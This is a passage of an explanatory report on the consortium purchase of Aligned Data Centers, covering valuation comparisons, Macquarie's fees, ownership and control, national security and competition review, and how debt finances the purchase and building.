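The comparison can also be reversed to estimate the most capacity Aligned could have had in operation. While demand is strong, a finished and leased data centre should be worth at least what it would cost to build. If each working megawatt was worth at least $11.1 million, $40 billion would pay for no more than 3.6 GW, even with nothing left over for land, patents or plans. Aligned's three unfinished campuses in Pennsylvania, Texas and Maryland, which account for about 2.8 GW of the total, imply nearly the same limit. The close match is partly luck, and the true figure is probably well below 3.6 GW.

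The planned capacity also still has to be paid for, and the enterprise value does not include that spending. At Joliet's cost, those three campuses alone would take about $31 billion to build, less whatever Aligned had already spent on them by the closing. A buyer who wants all 6.4 GW therefore has to pay the purchase price and then a second sum of similar size, of which the $5 billion of growth capital is a small part.

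Buyers of established companies usually prefer to compare enterprise value with yearly earnings, most often earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). A company with an enterprise value of $10 billion and EBITDA of $500 million sells for 20 times earnings. Neither side disclosed Aligned's earnings, so no reliable multiple is available. Even an accurate multiple would look high beside that of a company with only finished buildings, because Aligned's planned sites add to its value but not yet to its earnings.

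### Other large sales

Reported prices for other data centre sales do not all measure the same thing. The closest comparison is AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data centre company that Macquarie's funds also owned. Its 2024 sale valued it at A$24 billion, or about US$16 billion. Macquarie Asset Management said this figure included debt and planned capital expenditure, meaning money AirTrunk had yet to spend on building.

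Enterprise value excludes that future spending, so AirTrunk's was less than US$16 billion and Aligned's was more than two and a half times as large. If Aligned's figure also included future spending, it would be well above $40 billion, though how far above would depend on which of Aligned's plans were included.

Three American operators were acquired in 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom had much effect on prices. The buyers announced values of about $15 billion for CyrusOne, $11 billion for Switch and $10 billion for QTS. Each figure included debt, so they are much more comparable to Aligned's enterprise value than AirTrunk's price is. Together they total about $36 billion, less than Aligned alone. All three companies were publicly traded, so the offer price per share was public and anyone could work out what shareholders received. Aligned's private owners did not have to disclose what they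 received.

In September 2026 AIP was pursuing another large purchase, the Asia-Pacific business of Stack Infrastructure, which has data centres in Tokyo, Osaka, Sydney and Melbourne. The American Bazaar's *BlackRock-backed consortium in talks for $25 billion acquisition of Stack’s data centers* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that AIP and the Australian infrastructure investor IFM were in exclusive talks with the owner, Blue Owl Capital, meaning that Blue Owl had agreed not to negotiate with anyone else for a time. The buyers had not yet examined Stack's assets in detail, and the parties had not agreed on a price.

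Blue Owl had earlier explored a sale at more than $30 billion, while analysts suggested $20 billion to $25 billion. The report does not explain the gap, which could reflect ordinary bargaining or different treatment of debt and future building costs. The $25 billion is therefore only a rough guide to what a large data centre business could sell for in late 2026.

Blackstone's $5 billion deal with Amazon in November 2026 was for a very different kind of asset. Amazon will rent the 13 buildings back under a triple-net lease, according to *Blackstone, Amazon Web Services Sign $5B Data Center Deal* (Pascus, 2026). The tenant in such a lease pays the property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent, so the landlord has few costs and a predictable income.

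Pascus described the $5 billion as the size of a joint venture between the two companies. If that is the value of the whole venture, Blackstone's 75% share is worth about $3.75 billion before any debt. If it is the price of the 75% share, the buildings are worth about $6.7 billion in total. In either case, Blackstone bought into finished buildings with a tenant in place, while the Consortium also bought a development business, its land and its plans. The Amazon buildings are also powered shells, so the price excludes the cooling and electrical fittings that Aligned usually installs.

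### Whether it was the largest

Macquarie's claim that this was the largest sale by enterprise value is easily true of the sales above. When the deal closed in July 2026, The Next Web still called it the largest data centre acquisition on record, and *Transaction Tracker* also ranks it first.

Other descriptions are more cautious. Goldman wrote in October 2025 that the deal would be "among the largest" data centre transactions. At closing, Aligned called it "one of the largest private investments" so far in digital infrastructure, and Latham & Watkins, the seller's lawyers, used the same phrase. That phrase is consistent with Macquarie's description, because digital infrastructure also includes mobile-phone masts and fibre-optic networks, where there have been very large deals. The largest purchase of a data centre company is therefore not necessarily the largest investment in digital infrastructure.

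The $40 billion price was probably still the record in early December 2026. The Stack purchase would be well below that even at the $30 billion Blue Owl first hoped for, and Blackstone's deal with Amazon was an eighth of the size.

Aligned's sale set a record, but its rival Crusoe may be the more valuable data centre developer. In September 2026 Crusoe raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Valuations in funding rounds normally refer to equity alone, so this one should probably be compared with the $21 billion reported for Aligned's equity. However, Crusoe's investors bought only a small part of the company, and investors in funding rounds often get protections that ordinary shares lack, which can inflate the headline valuation.

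### What Macquarie and its investors gained

Most of the money from the sale goes to the investors in Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV and V and to the co-investors. Macquarie keeps only its fees and the profit on any of its own money that it invested.

These investors' profit is not public, but the available figures suggest a rough upper limit. If they received about $21 billion for the equity and had put more than $5 billion into Aligned's expansion, they made at most about $16 billion on the sale. The undisclosed sums they paid for their original stakes would reduce that figure, as would the fees of their financial advisers, eight banks led by Guggenheim Securities. The profit was unevenly spread because the fund that invested in 2018 bought into a company with two working sites, while those who joined the January 2025 round paid for a much larger company and agreed to sell it nine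 months later.

Macquarie earns two main kinds of fee from such funds. The base fee is a regular charge roughly proportional to the money it manages. The performance fee is a share of the profit, which Macquarie typically earns only if a fund or asset beats a benchmark set in advance.

Performance fees at Macquarie Asset Management rose 65% in the year to 31 March 2026, from A$837 million to A$1,381 million, according to Macquarie Group's *Management discussion and analysis* (2026). The fees came from several sources, including Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV, the co-investors in Aligned, a Korean private equity vehicle and funds for wealthy individuals. The accounts do not show how much came from Aligned.

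The full A$1,381 million was worth about US$900 million at the October 2025 exchange rate. Even if all of it had come from Aligned, it would equal only about 4% of the $21 billion reported for the equity. Performance fees still mattered to Macquarie's results. They rose by A$544 million, almost as much as the A$553 million increase in the asset management division's profit contribution, although the division's other gains and losses largely offset one another.

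Macquarie booked these fees in results it published on 8 May 2026, more than two months before the sale closed. Presenting the results, chief financial officer Frank Kwok said Macquarie typically records a performance fee only once a reversal is highly improbable (see Macquarie Group's *2026 Full Year Results Presentation* (2026)). It applies this test to a fund as a whole, so one good sale is not enough if later losses could wipe out the gain.

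By that standard, Macquarie was confident by the spring of 2026 that the fees were safe and, presumably, that the sale would go through. The fees therefore belong to the financial year that ended in March 2026, while the completion of the sale falls in the following one.

More performance fees may follow. The results do not list Macquarie Infrastructure Partners V, the younger of the two funds, as a source of them. Kwok said such fees usually come towards the end of a fund's life, and that the older fund was only now entering that stage, with Aligned as a major sale. But Macquarie generally stops earning a base fee on money once a fund returns it to investors, and Macquarie Group gave asset sales as one reason its base fees from private markets fell that year.

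The same results include a profit from the unrelated sale of another data centre company, Prime Data Centers. Prime was an investment of Macquarie Capital, a separate division that invests the group's own money.

Macquarie's shareholders welcomed the deal. Brandon How reported in *Macquarie shares gain on sale of Aligned Data Centers* that the shares were up 4.8% at A$228.32 shortly after midday in Sydney, following overnight news of the agreement. Financial shares overall were up 2.2%, so about 2.6 percentage points of the rise were specific to Macquarie.

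Macquarie had roughly 380 million shares, judging by its profit and earnings per share for the year, so the extra rise added about A$2 billion to its market value. That is more than the performance fees, before staff bonuses and tax, that it booked from all its funds in the same financial year. Investors may have expected further fees, or taken the sale price as a sign that Macquarie's other data centres and infrastructure were worth more than they had thought. The estimate also relies on a single midday share price, and part of the gain may have had other causes.

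## Who owns and controls Aligned

AIP, MGX and GIP have owned all of Aligned's equity since 21 July 2026. AFP's *Nvidia-backed consortium makes $40 billion AI data center deal* (2025) reported on the day of the agreement that the partners had not disclosed how they would split the equity, and no later disclosure has been found.

Of the companies connected with the deal, some supplied money and some manage it for others, while a few may have contributed only advice.

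### The parties and their roles

A fund manager, such as Macquarie or BlackRock, invests money that fund investors supply. An anchor investor is a fund investor that commits a large amount early, which helps the manager attract others. A direct co-investor buys its own stake in the company alongside the fund. It usually pays lower fees on that investment and can negotiate its own rights, such as a board seat.

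AIP also has founding partners, which set it up, and technology partners, which contribute expertise and contacts. Either kind of partner may also invest, but a partner's title alone is not proof that it has invested.

| Party | Role | Has it put in money? |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock and GIP | Fund manager; founding partners; GIP is a named buyer | Yes, probably most of it from clients |
| MGX | Founding partner; fund investor in AIP; direct co-investor | Yes, in both AIP and Aligned |
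| Kuwait Investment Authority | Anchor investor in AIP; its arm Wren House had an unspecified part in the purchase | Yes, in AIP |
| Temasek | Anchor investor in AIP | Yes, in AIP |
| Microsoft | Founding partner | Probably, but no sum is public |
| Nvidia | Technology partner and technical adviser | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Technology partner | Not confirmed |
| Cisco | Technology partner | Not confirmed |
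| GE Vernova and NextEra Energy | Collaborators on energy supply | No sign of it |

BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX founded AIP in September 2024 as the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership. In March 2025, BlackRock (2025) announced the present name and two new members, Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia was already AIP's technical adviser and kept that role.

By the time of the Aligned agreement, some accounts called Nvidia a founder of AIP. *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025), by the Consortium's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, lists it with the original four. The March 2025 announcement is better evidence because it dates from when Nvidia joined, six months after AIP started. MGX, BlackRock, GIP and Microsoft's *MGX, BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, and Microsoft Welcome Kuwait Investment Authority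 (KIA)* also names only four founders, and describes Nvidia, xAI and Cisco as technology partners.

None of these documents gives a sum that Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI or Cisco invested. But in the March 2025 announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of building AI infrastructure "as we invest together". The law firm Ropes & Gray lists xAI and the Kuwait Investment Authority as sources of "additional backing" for AIP. The Kuwait Investment Authority certainly invested, but xAI's backing may have been support without money.

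xAI itself changed hands before the purchase closed. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, so xAI's place in AIP now belongs to a part of SpaceX. The closing announcement that July mentions neither company, nor does it mention Microsoft, Nvidia or Cisco.

GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, and NextEra Energy, an American power company, are the furthest from ownership. Both agreed to work with AIP on supplying electricity to data centres, and GE Vernova also agreed to work on supply chain planning. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either would own part of what AIP buys.

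The Kuwait Investment Authority, a state fund that invests the country's oil wealth, joined AIP as its first "non-founder financial anchor investor". The phrase implies that at least one founder was already a financial anchor, but doesn't identify which. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, also made an anchor investment, and Ropes & Gray advised it on the transaction. In October 2025, the month it agreed to buy Aligned, AIP held its initial closing, the point at which a fund accepts its first binding commitments from investors.

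Kuwait may have a second, more direct interest in Aligned. Milbank (2026), another law firm, advised Wren House, the authority's arm for direct infrastructure investments, in connection with the completed purchase. An ordinary fund investor seldom needs its own lawyers when the fund buys a company, so Wren House probably negotiated a stake or rights of its own. Milbank's notice does not include an amount or list Wren House as a buyer.

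### How a manager can control a company it barely owns

Infrastructure funds are usually limited partnerships. The general partner, which belongs to the fund manager, makes the decisions. The limited partners are the investors, who supply nearly all the money. They stay out of day-to-day management, and in exchange they can normally lose no more than they put in.

Suppose that funds managed by BlackRock paid $15 billion of the reported $21 billion in equity, and that BlackRock itself contributed 2% of the $15 billion. BlackRock would have $300 million at stake, or 1.4% of Aligned's equity, but it would decide how to vote the funds' entire 71% stake. Its clients would take most of the funds' gains and losses. These numbers are invented, apart from the $21 billion, but managers commonly contribute a few per cent of a fund's money.

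The manager's contract with the investors limits what the fund may buy and how much it may borrow. Large investors often sit on a committee that rules on conflicts of interest, and they can usually remove a manager for serious misconduct. They also have influence because the manager needs their money for its next fund. But they can rarely stop it from replacing the chief executive of a company the fund owns or selling that company early.

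Shareholdings are also only a rough guide to control when a company has several owners. The owners normally sign a shareholders' agreement that sets out who appoints directors and who must consent to which decisions. An investor with 20% of the shares may be able to veto the budget, new debt or a sale, and one with 40% may have agreed to follow the manager's lead. Aligned's owners have not published their agreement, so even their exact shareholdings would not establish who controls the company.

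### What "BlackRock-led" means

"BlackRock-led" refers to who organised the purchase, since BlackRock owns GIP and its chief executive, Larry Fink, chairs AIP. BlackRock completed its takeover of GIP on 1 October 2024, weeks after the two companies helped to launch AIP. The closing announcement lists one press contact for AIP, BlackRock and GIP together and a different one for MGX, which is a small sign that BlackRock handles AIP's daily business.

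"BlackRock-led" does not mean that BlackRock's shareholders paid for most of Aligned, or that BlackRock can overrule MGX. A chairman normally runs a board's meetings and has one vote. AIP's voting rules are not public, so it is unclear whether MGX can veto AIP's large investments.

Some outlets name GIP or AIP as the consortium's leader, while Middle East AI News' *MGX-led consortium completes $40 billion Aligned buyout* names MGX. The buyers' own publicity also varies. Aligned's version of the closing announcement lists AIP first, while Abu Dhabi's version, Invest with Abu Dhabi's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP complete acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026), lists MGX first. The order probably reflects the intended readers more than the size of anyone's stake.

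The buyers also promised to preserve Aligned's "operational independence". At companies owned by investment funds, this usually means that managers run the sites, hire staff and negotiate with tenants. The owners' representatives on the board still approve the budget, large borrowings and major acquisitions, and can dismiss the chief executive. If Aligned follows this pattern, Andrew Schaap will decide how to build data centres within a budget that the Consortium approves.

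BlackRock described AIP in March 2025 as an open platform that works with partners on a non-exclusive basis. On that description, Aligned can lease to Microsoft's competitors and house chips that compete with Nvidia's. The promise of openness would matter most if an AIP partner wanted to lease Aligned's space or win its business on favourable terms. That conflict of interest bears on the charge of circular investment.

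### MGX and its money

MGX was barely two years old in June 2026, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). It has unusually close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its founding partners are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion, and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

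MGX also manages money for others, which makes it more like BlackRock. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that MGX had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Until then, Abu Dhabi had mostly invested its own oil wealth abroad.

It is not public whether this fund paid for any of Aligned. If it did, a foreign pension fund could own a small share of a data centre in Texas through MGX, with no say in how MGX votes. Not all of the money behind MGX's stake would then be Abu Dhabi's, although Abu Dhabi would still control the votes.

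MGX holds its interest in Aligned in at least two ways, directly and through AIP. The law firm Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* describes MGX as buying Aligned alongside AIP and GIP. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) also describes it as an investor in AIP. MGX's share of the profits may therefore be larger than its share of the votes. For example, if MGX owned 20% of Aligned directly and had supplied a tenth of the money behind AIP's 50% stake, it would receive 25% of the profits before fees. It would have only 20% of the votes, unless its position in AIP gave it influence over how AIP voted.

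MGX also has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develop advanced AI models and need large amounts of data centre capacity. Dina reported that MGX was exploring a deal worth several billion dollars for DayOne, a data centre company in Singapore, separately from AIP's talks to buy Stack's sites in the Asia-Pacific region.

American officials have worried about G42 in particular. In January 2024 the chairman of a House of Representatives committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links with Chinese companies. G42 said it was cutting those links, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a deal that the US and UAE governments supported. A reviewer assessing MGX's part in the Aligned purchase would probably have examined this history.

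### National security review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it or order a buyer to sell.

CFIUS has two tests, which the legal blog post *CFIUS and foreign investment review for AI data center deals* sets out. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review a smaller investment in certain sensitive businesses if the investor gains one of three things:

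- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat or observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director
- a part in substantive decisions about the business

The sensitive businesses are those that deal with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

Under the federal rules, control means the power to decide important matters, whether through votes, board seats, a contract or some other arrangement. An investor can have control without owning a majority of the shares or ever using that power. A veto over Aligned's budget could matter more than several extra percentage points of equity.

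The rules largely exempt a foreign investor from the test for smaller investments if it only puts money into a fund with an American general partner and gets neither sensitive technical information nor a say in the fund's decisions. Temasek's and Kuwait's investments in AIP may qualify. MGX is harder to exempt because it bought part of Aligned directly. It also helped found AIP, and its chief executive is AIP's vice chairman. If those roles gave MGX enough power over AIP, AIP could also count as a foreign investor.

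Filing with CFIUS is often voluntary, although the committee can open a review without one. Filing is generally compulsory when a foreign state owns at least 49% of an investor and that investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. MGX may well have met the 49% threshold, but its share of Aligned is unknown. It is also unclear whether Aligned counts as a sensitive business. The blog post argues that AI data centres routinely do, because AI is a controlled technology. But Aligned is mainly a landlord, and its tenants usually own the chips and the data.

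No CFIUS filing or decision on the purchase is publicly known. This is weak evidence that there was none, because federal law keeps filings confidential and companies choose whether to announce the result. Milbank's team for Wren House included two lawyers from its risk and national security practice, so at least one state investor took advice in this area, though the advice may have been that no filing was necessary.

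### Review by competition authorities

Competition authorities consider whether a purchase would leave customers with too little choice, which is a narrower question than the one CFIUS considers. A state investor with no other data centres might therefore worry CFIUS but not a competition authority.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to most large purchases to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days, before closing. A $40 billion purchase would almost certainly require notification unless an exemption applied. These filings are also confidential, although the commission publishes a notice when it ends the waiting period early. No notice or filing for Aligned has come to light.

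The agencies could have looked at GIP's earlier investments. GIP and the investment firm KKR bought CyrusOne, another American data centre landlord, in 2022, so Aligned and CyrusOne may now share an owner. But it is hard to argue that the purchase would reduce competition much, because tenants have many other landlords to choose from and hyperscalers can build their own data centres.

Latin American authorities became involved because Aligned owns ODATA. BNamericas reported Brazil's approval in January 2026, but the authority's own decision has not been found.

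Mexico has the best public record. Comisión Nacional Antimonopolio's *Primer Informe Trimestral 2026* (2026), a quarterly report by the country's competition commission, lists a case involving Aligned Energy Holdings, Mariana International Bidco and Mariana US Bidco. "Bidco" is a common name for a company that buyers create to make a purchase, and Aligned used to trade as Aligned Energy, so the case is almost certainly the Consortium's purchase. None of the three buyers appears by name. The parties notified the commission on 10 December 2025, and it decided the case on 20 March 2026.

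The commission was new when it received the case, having started work on 17 October 2025, two days after the parties signed the agreement. The law it works under cut the time for a decision from 60 working days to 30, and the possible extension from 40 to 20. Comisión Nacional Antimonopolio's *Informe de Actividades del Cuarto Trimestre de 2025* (2026) listed the Aligned case among 46 still pending at the end of the year.

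The review took 100 calendar days, which was slow by the commission's standards. In the first quarter of 2026, cases under the new law took an average of 18 working days when the commission did not extend the deadline and 48 when it did. The Aligned review probably needed an extension, further information from the parties, or both.

The commission approved the Aligned purchase without conditions. It decided 42 cases that quarter, approving 41 without conditions and blocking only Visa's purchase of 51% of the Mexican payments company Prosa. It objected to that deal partly because Visa could use information about transactions strategically. A similar concern could arise if a data centre's owner also invested in its tenants' competitors.

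In Chile, parties have to notify a merger only if their sales in the country meet certain thresholds, which Chambers' *Energy and Infrastructure M&A* (2025) puts at about $105 million combined and $19 million for each party. ODATA does not publish its Chilean sales, so an outsider cannot tell whether the purchase met them. There is no known decision on the purchase from authorities in Chile or in Colombia, where ODATA also operates.

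A 2024 decision by Chile's national competition authority allowed BlackRock to take control of GIP's management company without conditions (Fiscalía Nacional Económica, 2024). The decision concerned who owns GIP and did not approve the purchase of Aligned, which GIP agreed to more than a year later.

The approvals in Brazil and Mexico both came at least three months before the end of June 2026, so they do not explain the late closing. The reason is not public.

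### Whether foreign states should own data centres

The security case against state investors starts with the control and information a landlord has without touching a tenant's computers. The landlord controls the power, cooling and physical access, and its staff and contractors can enter much of the building. It also knows which customers are expanding, where, and how much power they have reserved. A foreign government with these details could learn a good deal about American AI development. In a crisis, it could also press the landlord to delay a project or neglect a site.

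MGX raises a more specific concern because its chairman is also a government's national security adviser. The company has stakes in three leading AI developers as well as in Aligned, so confidential information from several parts of the industry could reach the same people. A critic might also doubt that G42's break with China is permanent. The argument is that the United States should not have to rely on MGX's restraint, though none of this shows that MGX has misused information or intends to.

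Tenants have some protection. A hyperscaler usually locks its own halls, encrypts its data and controls who can reach its machines, so owning the building does not give an investor access to an AI model. But encryption does not protect the electricity supply, and smaller tenants may guard their halls less carefully.

One argument for admitting these investors is that the United States wants more data centres than American investors may be willing to pay for, and Gulf states have large sums to invest for decades. Another is that the United States would keep legal power over the buildings. A data centre in Ohio is subject to American law whoever owns it, and the government could restrict its owner or force a sale. An investor with billions of dollars in American property that can't be moved therefore has a lot to lose from a hostile act.

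There is also a diplomatic argument that Abu Dhabi will invest in AI somewhere, and American officials would rather it chose American partners over Chinese ones. In February 2025 a White House memorandum promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries that keep their distance from American adversaries. That May, when the United States agreed to help the UAE build a large AI campus, the White House said the UAE would also finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Buying existing data centres does not alone add capacity, but the Consortium's further $5 billion for Aligned could.

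These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a state can invest without getting access to the data centers. It can put billions into a fund that an American manager controls and learn little more than how the investment is performing. CFIUS can also require a direct investor to stay away from sites and customer information, accept American directors for sensitive matters and let outside monitors check its compliance. The main disagreement is over whether such conditions will hold for decades, since the government may lose interest in enforcing them and the investor may gain influence informally.

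The risk at Aligned therefore depends mostly on MGX's rights and less on the size of its investment. A small stake with a board seat and access to customer information would worry a reviewer more than a large stake with neither. The same applies to Wren House if it bought its own stake. The owners could address many of the security concerns by publishing who appoints Aligned's directors, which decisions need MGX's consent and what conditions, if any, CFIUS imposed.

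## How debt finances the purchase and the building

Aligned's finances involve three kinds of funding. The first is the money used to buy the company from Macquarie's funds and their co-investors. The second is Aligned's existing debt, which generally stays with a company when its owners change. The third is the mixture of equity and new loans that pays for new sites. Each has its own investors and lenders, but a loan taken out this year to build a data centre becomes part of Aligned's existing debt next year.

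### The purchase

The buyers' equity is reportedly $21 billion. The remaining $19 billion or so of the $40 billion enterprise value could include both loans for the purchase and Aligned's existing debt.

AIP aims to raise $30 billion of equity and borrow enough to invest up to $100 billion in total, of which debt would make up as much as 70%. BlackRock announced in January 2026 that AIP had raised $12.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal* (2026). In funds like this, "raised" usually means that investors are bound to provide the money when the manager asks for it. When the purchase closed in July, Aligned Data Centers described it as AIP's first investment and repeated both targets, but did not update the amount raised. No later figure appears to be public.

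Unless AIP raised much more between January and July, it could not have paid the $21 billion alone. Even if AIP put all $12.5 billion into Aligned, the other $8.5 billion would have had to come from GIP's funds, MGX or co-investors.

GIP's latest flagship fund, GIP V, is one possible source. ION Analytics' *GIP planning sixth flagship global infra fund* (2026) reports that the fund had raised $25.2 billion by 2025 and has invested about 60% of it. The article names two of its investments, an airport equipment company and a gas export project, but not Aligned. GIP V has a ten-year life and aims to earn 15% to 20% a year before fees. Rent from data centres rarely yields that much on its own, so a fund with that target has a strong reason to borrow.

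### The $5 billion of growth capital

The Consortium committed a further $5 billion to Aligned at closing, but it is not public whether the money is equity or debt, or when it will be paid in. Aligned called it "growth capital", and The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026) called it a "capital injection". Either term could cover new shares, a loan from the owners or a mixture.

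Equity is more likely than a loan, because the money comes from the owners and AIP exists largely to raise equity. Equity would give Aligned cash with no interest or repayment date. A loan from the owners would add to Aligned's debts, but it would work much like equity for outside lenders, who usually insist on being repaid first. The Consortium could also borrow some of the $5 billion itself and invest it in Aligned as equity. The owners would then owe the debt, and it would not appear in Aligned's accounts.

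The form of the $5 billion affects how much Aligned can build. At the $11.1 million per megawatt announced for the Joliet campus near Chicago, $5 billion alone would pay for about 450 MW, less than the 540 MW planned at Project Caprock. If the $5 billion is equity and Aligned borrows the other 70% of its building costs, as AIP's targets imply, it could spend about $16.7 billion, including $11.7 billion of new loans, and build 1.5 GW.

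### A loan for one building

In March 2024 the credit and insurance arm of the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend Aligned an initial $600 million for a new data centre in West Jordan, near Salt Lake City. Data Center Dynamics identified it as SLC-03, a two-storey, 80 MW build-to-suit facility, probably for a single client.

Blackstone (2024) described the loan as senior and secured. A senior lender has the right to be repaid before other lenders and the owners. A secured lender can take over particular property, here presumably the data centre, if the borrower fails to pay.

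Lenders normally pay out a construction loan in stages as the building goes up. An unfinished building earns nothing, so the borrower often uses part of the loan to pay the interest. Once the tenant starts paying rent, the riskiest period is over, and the owner can usually replace the loan with cheaper, longer-term debt.

The $600 million is $7.5 million per megawatt. If SLC-03 cost as much per megawatt as Joliet, it cost about $890 million, and the loan covered roughly two-thirds of that, leaving Aligned to fund the rest. The true share could be higher or lower, because Aligned has not published the building's cost and Blackstone called the $600 million "initial". By August 2025 Blackstone's commitments to Aligned had passed $1 billion, according to a headline in Telecom Ramblings' list of the company's announcements.

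All of the original $600 million came from insurance accounts that Blackstone manages. Insurers collect premiums long before they pay many of their claims, so they look for investments that produce steady income in the meantime. If SLC-03 failed badly enough for the loan to lose money, the loss would fall mainly on the insurers, with little or none on Blackstone.

### The January 2025 raise

A developer with dozens of sites also needs money it can use at more than one of them. Aligned raised such money in January 2025, with more than $5 billion of equity and more than $7 billion of debt commitments. Aligned Data Centers (2025) described the equity as "primary", which means the company issued new shares and kept the proceeds.

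Debt made up about 58% of this round, less than AIP's planned 70%. Equity suits the early stages of a project better than debt does, because a lender would have little to seize if the developer failed to get a connection or a permit. The equity also makes later loans easier to get, because lenders usually want the owners to have their own money at risk.

### The $2.58 billion revolving facility

In March 2026, between the agreement and the closing, Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced a $2.58 billion revolving credit facility. Using property as security, Aligned can borrow up to that limit, repay some of the money and borrow it again.

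Six properties in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia are the initial security for the facility. They are late-stage developments, meaning that Aligned had already leased much of the space and spent much of the construction money. Aligned's chief financial officer, Meghan Baivier, told CommercialSearch that the facility would mainly pay for work on these properties, but that Aligned could add and remove properties over time. Once a building was finished, Aligned could refinance it elsewhere, repay that part of the facility and borrow the same amount again for the next building.

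The lenders are mostly insurers and pension funds. PGIM, the investment arm of the American insurer Prudential Financial, was an anchor lender, and the others have not been named. Milbank (2026), the lenders' law firm, said the facility was structured to obtain an investment-grade rating from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which American state insurance regulators set common standards. An investment-grade loan has a fairly low risk of default. Regulators generally let insurers hold less capital against such loans, so insurers can charge less interest on them.

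The facility could get an investment-grade rating even if some of the buildings securing it were risky, because a lender can make a loan safer by lending a smaller share of the buildings' value, spreading the risk over several tenants or demanding repayment if the collateral loses value. The public announcements omit the facility's interest rate and the value of the six properties.

### Bonds backed by rent

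Securitisation suits finished data centres that already have paying tenants. The owner transfers a group of buildings and their leases to a separate company, which sells bonds, often called notes, to investors. The owner gets most of the cash at once, and the rent repays the investors over several years. If the owner goes bankrupt, the separate company is supposed to stay out of the bankruptcy, so the rent continues to reach the noteholders.

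Aligned has issued securitised notes for years. Connect CRE's *Aligned Subsidiary Issues $1.4B in Securitized Notes* described Aligned's first issue, of $1.35 billion, as the largest debut of any data centre securitisation. On 28 July 2026, Aligned announced another $1.183 billion of notes, its first since 2023. It had planned to sell $905 million, but strong demand let it raise about 30% more.

The notes come in two classes, A-2-I and B. Rent from the 14 customers on the four campuses is distributed in a fixed order, called a waterfall. It typically covers the costs of running the buildings first, then payments to the Class A noteholders, then payments to the Class B noteholders, and Aligned receives whatever is left. Class B investors normally receive a higher interest rate because they have a greater risk of loss.

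Large investment-grade companies pay more than 90% of the adjusted base rent behind these notes. Their credit makes missed payments unlikely while the leases last, but they can still leave when the leases end. KBRA (2026) tests notes like these by estimating how much cash the properties can sustainably produce, then running that cash through the payment waterfall under unfavourable scenarios.

Aligned expects to repay both classes within five years, by the "anticipated repayment date." If it misses that date, the interest rate typically rises and the surplus rent goes to the noteholders until they are repaid. Missing the date is normally not a default, so Aligned would lose income from the four campuses but would not immediately lose the campuses.

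Aligned said that it would use the proceeds of the July notes to pay for new developments, refinance debts that were about to fall due and fill required reserve accounts. Only part of the $1.183 billion is therefore additional debt.

Adding up Aligned's announced borrowing does not give its total debt. The first notes, Blackstone's loans, the January 2025 commitments and the March 2026 facility come to about $12 billion at their full limits, but some of these sums may overlap, and Aligned may have repaid others or never drawn them. The total also leaves out the 2023 notes and a "green financing" that ODATA arranged in September 2025. The announced borrowing therefore doesn't explain the whole $19 billion gap between Aligned's enterprise value and the reported equity.

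### How leverage magnifies gains and losses

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to buy or build more than the owners' money alone could pay for. The lenders' claim stays the same when the value of the business changes, so the owners take the whole gain or loss. As long as the owners have some equity left, the effect is:

percentage change in equity = percentage change in value ÷ equity's share of value

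The table applies this to a business worth $40 billion. One column counts the full $19 billion gap at Aligned as debt, though some of it may belong to other investors. The other uses the 70% debt share that AIP's targets imply.

| | $19 billion of debt | 70% debt |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the business | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Debt | $19 billion | $28 billion |
| Equity | $21 billion | $12 billion |
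| Equity after a 10% fall in value | $17 billion | $8 billion |
| Loss to the owners | 19% | 33% |
| Fall in value that leaves no equity | 52.5% | 30% |

A 10% rise would increase the owners' equity by the same percentages. The 70% debt share is a possible maximum across all of AIP's investments, and there is no evidence that Aligned has borrowed that much. But Aligned's leverage could rise if it pays for new sites mostly with loans.

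Owners accept the larger losses because borrowing also increases their income when the business earns more than its debt costs. Suppose the $40 billion business earns $3.2 billion a year before interest, or 8% of its value, and can borrow at 6%. These rates are invented, and Aligned probably earns much less than 8% now because its planned sites bring in no rent.

With no debt, the owners earn 8%. With $19 billion of debt, they pay $1.14 billion in interest and keep $2.06 billion, or 9.8% of the $21 billion they invested. With $28 billion of debt, they keep $1.52 billion, or 12.7% of the $12 billion they invested. But if earnings fell by half, to $1.6 billion, they would still have $460 million after paying interest on the smaller debt, and would be $80 million short of the interest on the larger one.

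### When loans fall due before the rent has repaid them

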